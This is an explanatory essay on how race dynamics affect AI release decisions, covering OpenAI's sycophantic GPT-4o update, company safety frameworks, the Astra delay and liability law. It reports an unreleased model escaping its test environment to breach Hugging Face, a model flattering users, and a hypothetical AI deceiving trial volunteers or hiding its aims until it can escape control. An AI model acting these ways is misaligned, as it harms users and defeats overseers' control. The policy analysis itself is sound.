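# Competitive pressure, release speed and responsibility in AI development, and whether law should require deliberation before release

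## What is in dispute: competition, time and thought before a release

AI companies build AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sell access to them. Among the best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. They compete for the same customers and investors, and each stands to gain by releasing a better model before the others do. A release makes a model or product available outside the company, whether to a few partners or to everyone. Critics argue that the pressure to release first leaves practitioners, the people who design, train, test and ship these systems, too little time to think about how a release may affect users. They also cite long working hours. Some critics want the law to require this deliberation before a release. Their opponents reply that companies can correct faults as they appear, or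 that a country that slows down lets its rivals take the lead.

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter warning of an "out-of-control race", according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. By September 2026, people inside the companies were making the same point. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote of it and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Both statements appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

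### How a model reaches the public

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and encouraged them to act rashly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this otherwise ordinary release and its withdrawal in unusual detail.

Practitioners begin by training a base model further on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Practitioners must choose the signals and how much each counts, so they are already deciding during training how the product will treat people.

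The next step is evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. OpenAI runs automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests check whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and how the model answers questions about suicide or health. For the most capable models, the company adds tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it asks people inside and outside the company to try to make the model misbehave. Last, it gives the new version to a small number of users, which is technically already a release, and looks at their ratings and habits.

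If the company finds a dangerous capability during the evaluations, it has to add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse, or limiting access to trusted customers. Most leading companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which risks require which safeguards and which require a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write up the test results for a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, who judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. After a second report, on the safeguards, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose different conditions.

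They only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and can do so without them, though the board may reverse the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer". The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

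With a major release, the company usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and then monitors how the model performs in use. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update to users over a Thursday and Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see that the model was not behaving as it should. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Releasing a product early or in stages and correcting it based on what its use reveals is called iterative deployment.

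OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet new laws, includes smaller disasters (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident) and commits it to writing down why it accepts any remaining risk. A flattering chatbot falls far short of both thresholds. OpenAI's went through the ordinary product review, which the company admitted was "less robust and formalized". Much of what critics worry about is a product's effect on the person using it, which that lighter review handles.

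Practitioners could stop and think at any of these stages, including well before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. The company had a recent reason to consider earlier review. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so a review just before release would have come too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Using a model inside the company, before or instead of releasing it, carries its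 own risks, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and release.

### Testing, deliberation, delay and outside approval

People who ask for "more care before release" may want any of four things, and a company can have one without the others.

Testing produces information about a model, while deliberation means considering who may be harmed and whether to proceed, with the power to change or stop the product. Academic writers on responsible innovation usually ask for more. According to *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten proposed in 2013 that innovators should anticipate consequences, involve the people affected, question their own assumptions and be able to change course. The first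 definition doesn't require involving the people affected, so a company can meet it by deliberating in private.

The GPT-4o update is close to a pure case of testing without much deliberation, because OpenAI had plenty of data but had given little thought to who might come to harm. The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI did consider holding the update back for that reason, but sided with the users' ratings. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. By its own account, people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was not a primary focus.

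Deliberation can also happen without testing or delay. At the first design meeting for a companion chatbot, for example, someone might ask what the product would do to a lonely fourteen-year-old, and the team might decide to sell it only to adults. They would have decided this before there was anything to test, and without moving the launch date.

The value of a delay depends on what a company does with the time. If a shipment of chips arrives two months late, the launch slips two months, and everyone may spend them on marketing. OpenAI's handling of Astra, its next major model, is an example of a delay put to some use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of test results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had reached that conclusion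 the night before, which suggests that deliberation can be quick. Eleven days later, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new work on monitoring, security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). According to Constantin, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, and the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed. By 1 September, the date of its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It released Astra that month.

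Outside approval means that somebody beyond the company must agree before a release. It too can happen without deliberation. An agency might clear a model because every box on the application form is filled in, though nobody at the company or the agency has thought about the product. The companies' own frameworks mostly have the opposite gap, with a good deal of internal testing and review but no outsider who can refuse a release. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek the views of outside experts, including independent evaluators who test its models. Anthropic commits to getting a public outside review of its risk reports in certain cases, and asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. The reviewers can criticise the reasoning but can't block the model.

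### Three claims in one complaint

The usual complaint combines three claims: that competition shortens the time before release, that having less time makes decisions less responsible, and that law can restore what was lost. Ethics Unwrapped made the first claim in early 2025, writing that AI firms had moved quickly from debating whether to launch products at all to launching them while discussing the ethics, because incentives sometimes "overwhelm moral constraints". Race dynamics is the usual name for this pressure on each competitor to take less care because rivals may get ahead.

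Some evidence suggests that the time spent on review before a release has shrunk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. But shorter reviews don't show that competition caused the cuts. OpenAI attributes its faster releases to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models with less training than before, and says it therefore needs evaluations that can keep up. Both explanations may be true, and it is hard to separate the effect of a rival's launch date from the effect of a company's own ability to go faster.

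Even if competition did shorten the reviews, decisions might be no worse. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, took this view when he said that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". If software now does in an hour what testers used to do in a week, the company loses nothing by finishing sooner. This argument is fair for testing but weaker for deliberation, because faster tests don't give anyone more time to argue over the results.

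The GPT-4o episode, by contrast, suggests that not every bad release is a rushed one. OpenAI blamed missing tests and too much faith in user ratings, and did not mention a shortage of time. An extra month of the same tests might well have led to the same decision. But this is only one case, and companies rarely volunteer that they were in a hurry.

Even if rushing makes decisions worse, a law might not help. Companies could complete the required paperwork and go on deciding as before, or the pressure could come from foreign firms that the law doesn't cover, which is Bessent's worry. A law might also help in cases where rushing wasn't the problem. Mandatory testing for sycophancy, for example, might have caught the GPT-4o fault without delaying the release much.

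### Two companies and a market worth 100

A small example shows why companies might rush even when none of them wants to. Two companies are about to release rival products that will earn 100 in total profit. If they release together, each gets 50. If one rushes and releases first, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Rushing costs a company an expected 10 in fixing faults, lost customers and occasional lawsuits.

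| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 50 (rival gets 50) | 30 (rival gets 60) |
| **Company rushes** | 60 (rival gets 30) | 40 (rival gets 40) |

If its rival is careful, a company earns 50 by being careful too, or 60 by rushing (70 less 10). If its rival rushes, the company earns 30 by being careful, as the slower firm, or 40 by rushing (an even split of 50, less 10). Rushing earns 10 more in both cases, so each company does better by rushing whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and release at the same time, as they would have if both had been careful, but each earns 40 instead of 50.

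Speed is worth 20 to a company whatever its rival does (70 instead of 50, or 50 instead of 30), so rushing stops being worthwhile once the company's loss from it exceeds 20. If that loss rises only from 10 to 15, both companies still rush and end up with 35 each.

The 10 covers only the company's own losses. The table leaves out harm to strangers and to users who never sue, unless somebody makes the company pay for it. It also leaves out any benefit the public gets from having the product sooner. The example assumes two equal firms, one round and a fixed prize. Formal models of races relax these assumptions, which can change the answer.

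Anthropic describes its own position in similar terms. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy, citing a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It corresponds to the case in the table where one company turns careful while its rival keeps rushing, and the careful company drops from 40 to 30 while the rival rises from 40 to 60. OpenAI likewise may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully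 rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

There are three broad positions on what to do about this. The first is that companies should release early, correct faults found in use, and face liability (a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened) heavy enough to make carelessness unprofitable. The second is that companies should slow themselves, either individually through their own safety frameworks or together through pacing, which means deliberately adjusting the speed of frontier development, usually by agreement among competitors. The third is that only a pre-release duty, a legal requirement that companies must meet before releasing a model or product, will make every competitor stop and think. Many people hold more than one of these positions. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), for example, OpenAI asks for both collective action among developers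 and government intervention.

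## The case for releasing early, correcting faults in use and paying for harm

Supporters of early release think a company learns most about a product from the people who use it, so they consider it responsible to release early and watch closely. This practice comes from ordinary software, where it worked well for a long time.

### From Linux to ChatGPT

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond described how Linus Torvalds had built Linux, a free operating system. Torvalds released new versions constantly, sometimes more than one a day in 1991, and volunteers told him what was broken. Raymond advised other programmers to release early, release often and listen to their customers, because if enough people look at a fault, it will usually be obvious to one of them. Unlike most customers, though, the Linux volunteers had knowingly chosen unfinished software, many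 of them could program, and they often sent a repair along with the complaint.

Web companies also released early, but to ordinary customers. A company that runs a program on its own servers can change it for everybody within minutes, so mistakes are far easier to fix than they were when software came on a disc. Facebook's motto was "Move fast and break things", and in a 2012 letter to investors its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that a company that never breaks anything probably isn't moving fast enough. Two years later he changed the motto to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", because Facebook was losing too much time going back to fix bugs. Zuckerberg was talking about code, though critics have since used the old motto to criticize what Facebook did to its users. Releasing early depends mainly on faults being easy to fix, as his reason for dropping the motto shows.

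OpenAI was cautious at first. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of passable English, but declined to release the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Instead it published a model less than a tenth of the size, followed by larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November. By then it had watched for misuse for nearly nine months and found no strong evidence of any.

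Many researchers objected when OpenAI held back the full-size GPT-2. Their field expects people to publish software promptly along with their results, as Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Holding a model back also works only if others do the same. In June 2019 an undergraduate announced that he had reproduced GPT-2, though he decided not to publish his copy. Two computer science graduates published a full-size version that August, so OpenAI's precaution delayed public access by about six months.

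When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let customers send it text through an interface. This let OpenAI monitor how customers used the model and cut off anyone who misused it, which it couldn't have done if anybody could download the model. Before the release, people had worried mostly about political propaganda. By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, many of whom were using it for other purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products.

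OpenAI eventually turned this experience into a doctrine, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, a system that can do most of what people can do), to arrive in one jump. On that view, companies can only rehearse for it, partly by treating weak models with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI now explains its handling of GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and believes that a company makes the next one safe by learning from the current one.

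That change of view matters because the faults in today's model are a fair guide to next year's if each model differs only a little from the last. If capabilities sometimes jump, a company can spend two years learning about the wrong faults. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which is at least some evidence for jumps.

In *Ten years*, a retrospective on OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to deal with each level of capability in turn, because "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time". He added that this wasn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when the company would have to solve serious problems with governments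 and other developers before going further. He called the old fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he said it had led the company to iterative deployment. The worry was misplaced in the sense that nothing much happened, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February 2019. Its response then, to release the model in stages and watch the effects, looks a lot like the strategy Altman now praises.

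Since the Hugging Face breach, Altman has both defended the strategy and qualified it. In September he told an interviewer that progress on alignment and safety would set the company's pace from then on (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). At a *New York Times* conference on 18 November, he described the summer's incidents as lessons and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe (凤凰网, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*, 2026, in Chinese). He also called the race dynamic "a bad thing" there and asked for more caution (Katz, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, 2026).

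The latest statement is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, credit competition with driving progress and giving people choice. They also propose evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, read this as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". If OpenAI means it, the company now wants ordinary faults corrected after early release but safeguards against the worst ones proven beforehand, which the pure form of this position would not require.

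### The arguments against waiting

Adam Thierer made the fullest case for early release as public policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), written at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He argued that the law should let people try new technologies and business models unless opponents can show that serious harm is likely, and that society can deal with other problems as they arise. He opposed the precautionary principle, under which innovators must show that a product is safe before selling it. He wrote that nobody can rule out every bad outcome in advance, so basing policy on the worst cases prevents the best outcomes from ever happening. He would accept restraint in advance where the harm is probable, immediate, and irreversible or catastrophic. For everything else he relied on education, social norms, lawsuits and laws against deceiving consumers.

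Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In the 1990s the United States let companies start online businesses without asking permission, and American firms came to dominate the world market. But Section 230 of a 1996 US law also shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, so the early internet firms did not have to pay for a large class of harms. The example therefore does not by itself support a policy of releasing early and making companies pay for their mistakes.

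The strongest of these arguments is probably that use reveals faults that testing misses. A company might have a few hundred testers, who know that they are testing, while its users may number in the hundreds of millions and have purposes that no tester would think of. A ten-minute test also can't find faults that take time to develop, such as a conversation that starts to go wrong in its third week. OpenAI's staff noticed the flattery in its GPT-4o update within days of release. But the argument supports a small release under close watch much better than a launch to everyone. OpenAI had first tried that update on a small group, who liked it, so even a small release helps only if staff are looking for the right thing.

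Altman's point about co-evolution is that people adapt better to small steps. Teachers who met a weak chatbot in 2022 could start changing their exams before a strong one arrived. Had OpenAI kept its models private for several years and then released only the best one, schools would have had to adjust all at once. This seems right, but it depends on the time between steps as well as their size. If companies race, the next model may arrive before people have adjusted to the last one, so that small steps add up to a large one.

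Delay also withholds benefits. Altman argues that as models get better at finding security flaws, people need to use them quickly to repair open-source software and critical infrastructure. A developer who holds back such a model also keeps it from the people who would use it to make those repairs. In October 2026 he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He wouldn't give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He made an exception for "catastrophic risks", such as a serious loss of control to AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*).

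This argument weighs total benefits against total harms, but the people who gain are often not the people who get hurt. Drug regulators have had to weigh the same kind of trade-off for decades. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam isn't compensated by the fact that someone else has an excellent AI tutor. Supporters of early release say the company should pay her, which is one reason they need liability to work.

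They also argue that regulators know less about a model than the company that builds it. The company sees the training, the test results and the records of use, while officials see a summary, often of a model that the company is about to replace. A detailed rule can be out of date before it takes effect. But companies also misjudge risks, as OpenAI did when it overestimated the danger of GPT-2 and underestimated that of its escaped model. A company may also have a reason to take a risk even if it understands that risk better than anyone else.

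### When four more weeks are worth it

None of this shows that a company should never wait. Suppose it could test a model for w more weeks before releasing it. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × d(w) × H > b × w

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, d(w) is the chance that w weeks of testing would find it, H is the harm the fault would do in use before the company corrected it, and b is the benefit of having the product for a week. The left side is the harm that waiting prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit lost by waiting.

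Suppose a product has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause harm H, four weeks of testing would have a 60% chance of finding the fault, and each week of use brings a benefit of 1. If H is 100, waiting four weeks prevents an expected harm of 6 and gives up a benefit of 4, so the company should wait. If H is 20, waiting prevents an expected harm of only 1.2 for the same lost benefit, so the company should release now. The expected harm prevented equals the lost benefit when H is about 67.

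The company can also decide week by week whether to keep testing. Suppose each week has a one in five chance of catching a fault that earlier weeks missed, so that four weeks have a roughly 0.6 chance of catching it. With H at 100, the first week prevents 2 units of harm on average and the fourth just over 1. The fifth prevents about 0.8, which is less than the benefit lost by delaying release another week, so the company should stop after four. With H at 20, even the first week prevents only 0.4, so the company should release without this testing. With H at 1,000, it should test for fourteen weeks.

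A limited release, a form of iterative deployment, is sometimes better than either immediate full release or in-house testing. Suppose the company gives the model to a tenth of its users for four weeks, and real use has a 0.8 chance of exposing the fault, compared with 0.6 for testing. The limited release withholds 3.6 units of benefit instead of 4. It prevents 7.2 units of harm on average, allowing for the tenth of users who still suffer the fault. The net gain is 3.6, compared with 2 for four weeks of in-house testing. If real use is no more likely than testing to expose the fault, the net gain from limited release falls to 1.8, slightly less than that from in-house testing.

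The case for early release depends almost entirely on H, which counts only the harm done before the correction. Two people can agree about a model's faults and still disagree about releasing it, because only one of them trusts the repairs. H is small, at least for most users, if staff can withdraw a flattering chatbot in four days, but it is enormous if somebody uses a model to make a weapon, however fast the staff react. Nobody knows p or H for a new model, and the people estimating them usually work for the company that wants to launch it.

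That company's calculation is also different. It counts the harm it expects to pay for, the benefit it can charge for and any customers it takes from a slower rival. Winning those customers may be worth a great deal to the company, as in the two-company example, but not much to the public. Suppose four weeks of testing would prevent 6 units of harm and cost the company 4 units of profit. A company that expects to pay for all the harm will wait. One that expects to pay for half will release, because it weighs 3 units of harm against 4 of profit. For the company to wait, liability must make it expect to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm.

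### Can liability do that?

Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Trump is among those who cite civil or criminal liability as a reason to be confident that AI can go ahead safely. Economists have a standard way to judge whether that confidence is reasonable. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) compared making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their conduct beforehand. He found that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

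Differences in what companies and officials know mostly favour liability. If a company knows its risks and the cost of reducing them better than an official does, it makes sense to make the company pay for any harm and let it choose its own precautions. An official with worse information will demand too much care from some companies and too little from others. AI companies know far more than outsiders about their own models. They have less of an advantage in judging how a chatbot affects a user over months, which a public health agency might be better placed to study, and in judging the risk from biological weapons, about which governments hold secrets that companies lack.

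A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A firm with assets of 50 loses 50 whether it does damage of 50 or 5,000, so it has no financial reason to prevent the extra damage. The leading AI companies look able to pay for a great many everyday injuries, since Mills describes OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations. They couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $13 million when they weigh up safety rules, so those deaths would come to $13 trillion. A start-up that builds a companion app on somebody else's model might not be able to pay for one death.

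Victims may also never sue, because they don't know what hurt them, their individual losses are too small to justify a lawyer, or the harm appears so late that the evidence has gone. Chatbot conversations leave transcripts, which are far better evidence than most victims of pollution get, and families have used them in court. But someone who receives a scam email can't tell which model wrote it, and a person who slowly drops their friends in favour of a chatbot may not think of that as an injury. If only three in ten victims sue, and each recovers everything, the company pays for 30% of the harm, well below the two-thirds it needed to expect to pay in the example above.

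Liability also costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to examine safe products along with dangerous ones. This is a strong reason to prefer liability for the thousands of small applications built on AI models. It matters much less at the frontier, where there are only a few companies. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years, and examiners' wages would be tiny by comparison.

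Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should generally face direct constraints, while the courts could mostly handle typical accidents. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both usually works better than using either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak when injurers can't pay or don't get sued, so each tool can make up for some of the other's failures. This weakens the case for replacing rules with liability. By Shavell's tests, liability works quite well when a rich company's ordinary product hurts identifiable people, but badly for rare disasters.

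### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has tried to make liability deter disasters too. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate, so US liability law does little to discourage the gravest risks. He would make the company pay earlier, when one of its systems does modest harm that could easily have been much worse.

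Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug company. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. This exposes the system's misconduct, and its developer will probably retrain it or shut it down. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* points out that a system that understood its situation better might have behaved perfectly until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover the volunteers' injuries, but not the risk the developer imposed on everyone else by deploying a system whose aims it didn't understand. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages for that risk.

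Suppose that in any year a system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an incident like the clinical trial, with $10 million in injuries, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The injuries cost $100,000 a year on average and the catastrophe $10 million. A company that pays only for the injuries therefore pays for about 1% of the expected harm. To make it pay for the rest, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages to each incident, since a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion also averages $10 million a year.

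A company might respond by preventing only the incidents. It could train the system to stop doing embarrassing things in clinical trials and leave the underlying problem alone, or even hide it. Weil therefore wants punitive damages to be high where the precautions that prevent a small harm would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and low where they wouldn't. Judges and juries would have to estimate how closely the two risks are linked, as well as the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil concedes that the scheme wouldn't work well if near misses are rare, or if companies expect them to be. If the most dangerous systems cause no smaller incidents first, courts will have no case in which to award the damages.

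American law would have to change substantially first. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that claimants usually have to prove negligence and that courts greatly limit punitive damages. He proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. The limit on punitive damages may be harder to remove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example above is a hundred times the ordinary damages. Weil is highly confident of his account of the law's gaps but admits that his remedies are much more controversial.

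In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, he also proposed that companies should have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. That would help when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes. It would also bring back a kind of approval before release, because no insurer would cover a model without asking what it can do, and a developer that couldn't get insurance couldn't launch.

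Other supporters of liability expect less of it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a gap-filler until governments write proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem that companies create risks for other people and don't bear the cost. By Shavell's tests, Weil's opponents have the stronger argument about catastrophes, at least until somebody shows that a court can calculate damages for a near miss.

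### Liability law at the end of 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to sue over software. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the company's own servers. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Recognised psychological harm counts as damage, which matters for chatbots. A court can order the company to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

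Under the directive, a company that ships first and fixes later remains responsible for faults it introduces in an update, and for harm that results when it fails to supply a security update the product needed. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because its own tests missed it. Member states may withhold this defence. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, and it has no equivalent of Weil's punitive damages. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on carelessness, but abandoned it in 2025.

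US states have begun to sue, starting with Florida, which filed a case against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that they knowingly released and marketed ChatGPT, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. In its complaint, Florida blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Florida wants civil penalties. It also wants a court order to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues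 OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also say these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tested the product. The states have yet to prove any of this. OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" which many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards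 and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

These cases don't fit Shavell's picture exactly. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, which punish deception and can force a company to change its product. But compensation for the injured depends mainly on the dozens of private suits. States can, however, sue over harms too small or too scattered for individuals to bring to court, and they can win large sums. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of its platforms, and promised stronger protections for children. Dozens of states had sued it in 2023.

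The lag is a problem for anyone who relies on liability to keep companies from releasing products too early. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first state sued three and a half years later. Fortune notes that all the October allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI can present that version as an example of correcting faults in use. The states doubt that the current product is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

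## The case for companies slowing themselves, alone or by agreement

The main reason to let companies set their own pace is that they can act quickly. A company that finds something alarming in its own tests can stop work within days, whereas lawsuits can arrive years after a release. Company staff also see the evidence first. In August 2026 the White House heard about the delay to Astra because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, according to an official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even the legislators behind the leading state AI laws wrote, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), that AI will probably advance faster than governments can currently act.

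Goodwill on launch day is a weak protection, so supporters want companies to decide in advance what would make them stop.

### From threshold to halt

A company writes its safety framework before it has a dangerous model, when it is still easy to promise to stop. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months.

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show how such a framework works. The company first limits the framework to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These are roughly the cases where releasing early and fixing later works worst.

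Under its thresholds, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks small, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

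Before a release, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores they chose beforehand as warning signs. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker may get around the refusals. If the results are unclear, experts investigate further. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release.

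If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI hadn't specified them when it wrote the rule, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, when it was already restricting work on the model.

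### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer, one from its framework and the other from the breach of Hugging Face. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the breach. When Astra's test results came in, OpenAI stopped any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and on 18 August it reported that a significant number of these jobs were still on hold. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

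OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and paying customers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release came four weeks after OpenAI became alarmed.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). But in its post on the pause, it named the breach as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. It is hard to know how much the framework would have achieved without the breach.

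It is also debatable whether this was the halt that the framework requires. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests throughout. Defenders could say that it specified new controls and stopped whatever fell short of them, as the rule requires. Critics could reply that OpenAI wrote the missing standard when it already had the model, then concluded within weeks that it had met that standard.

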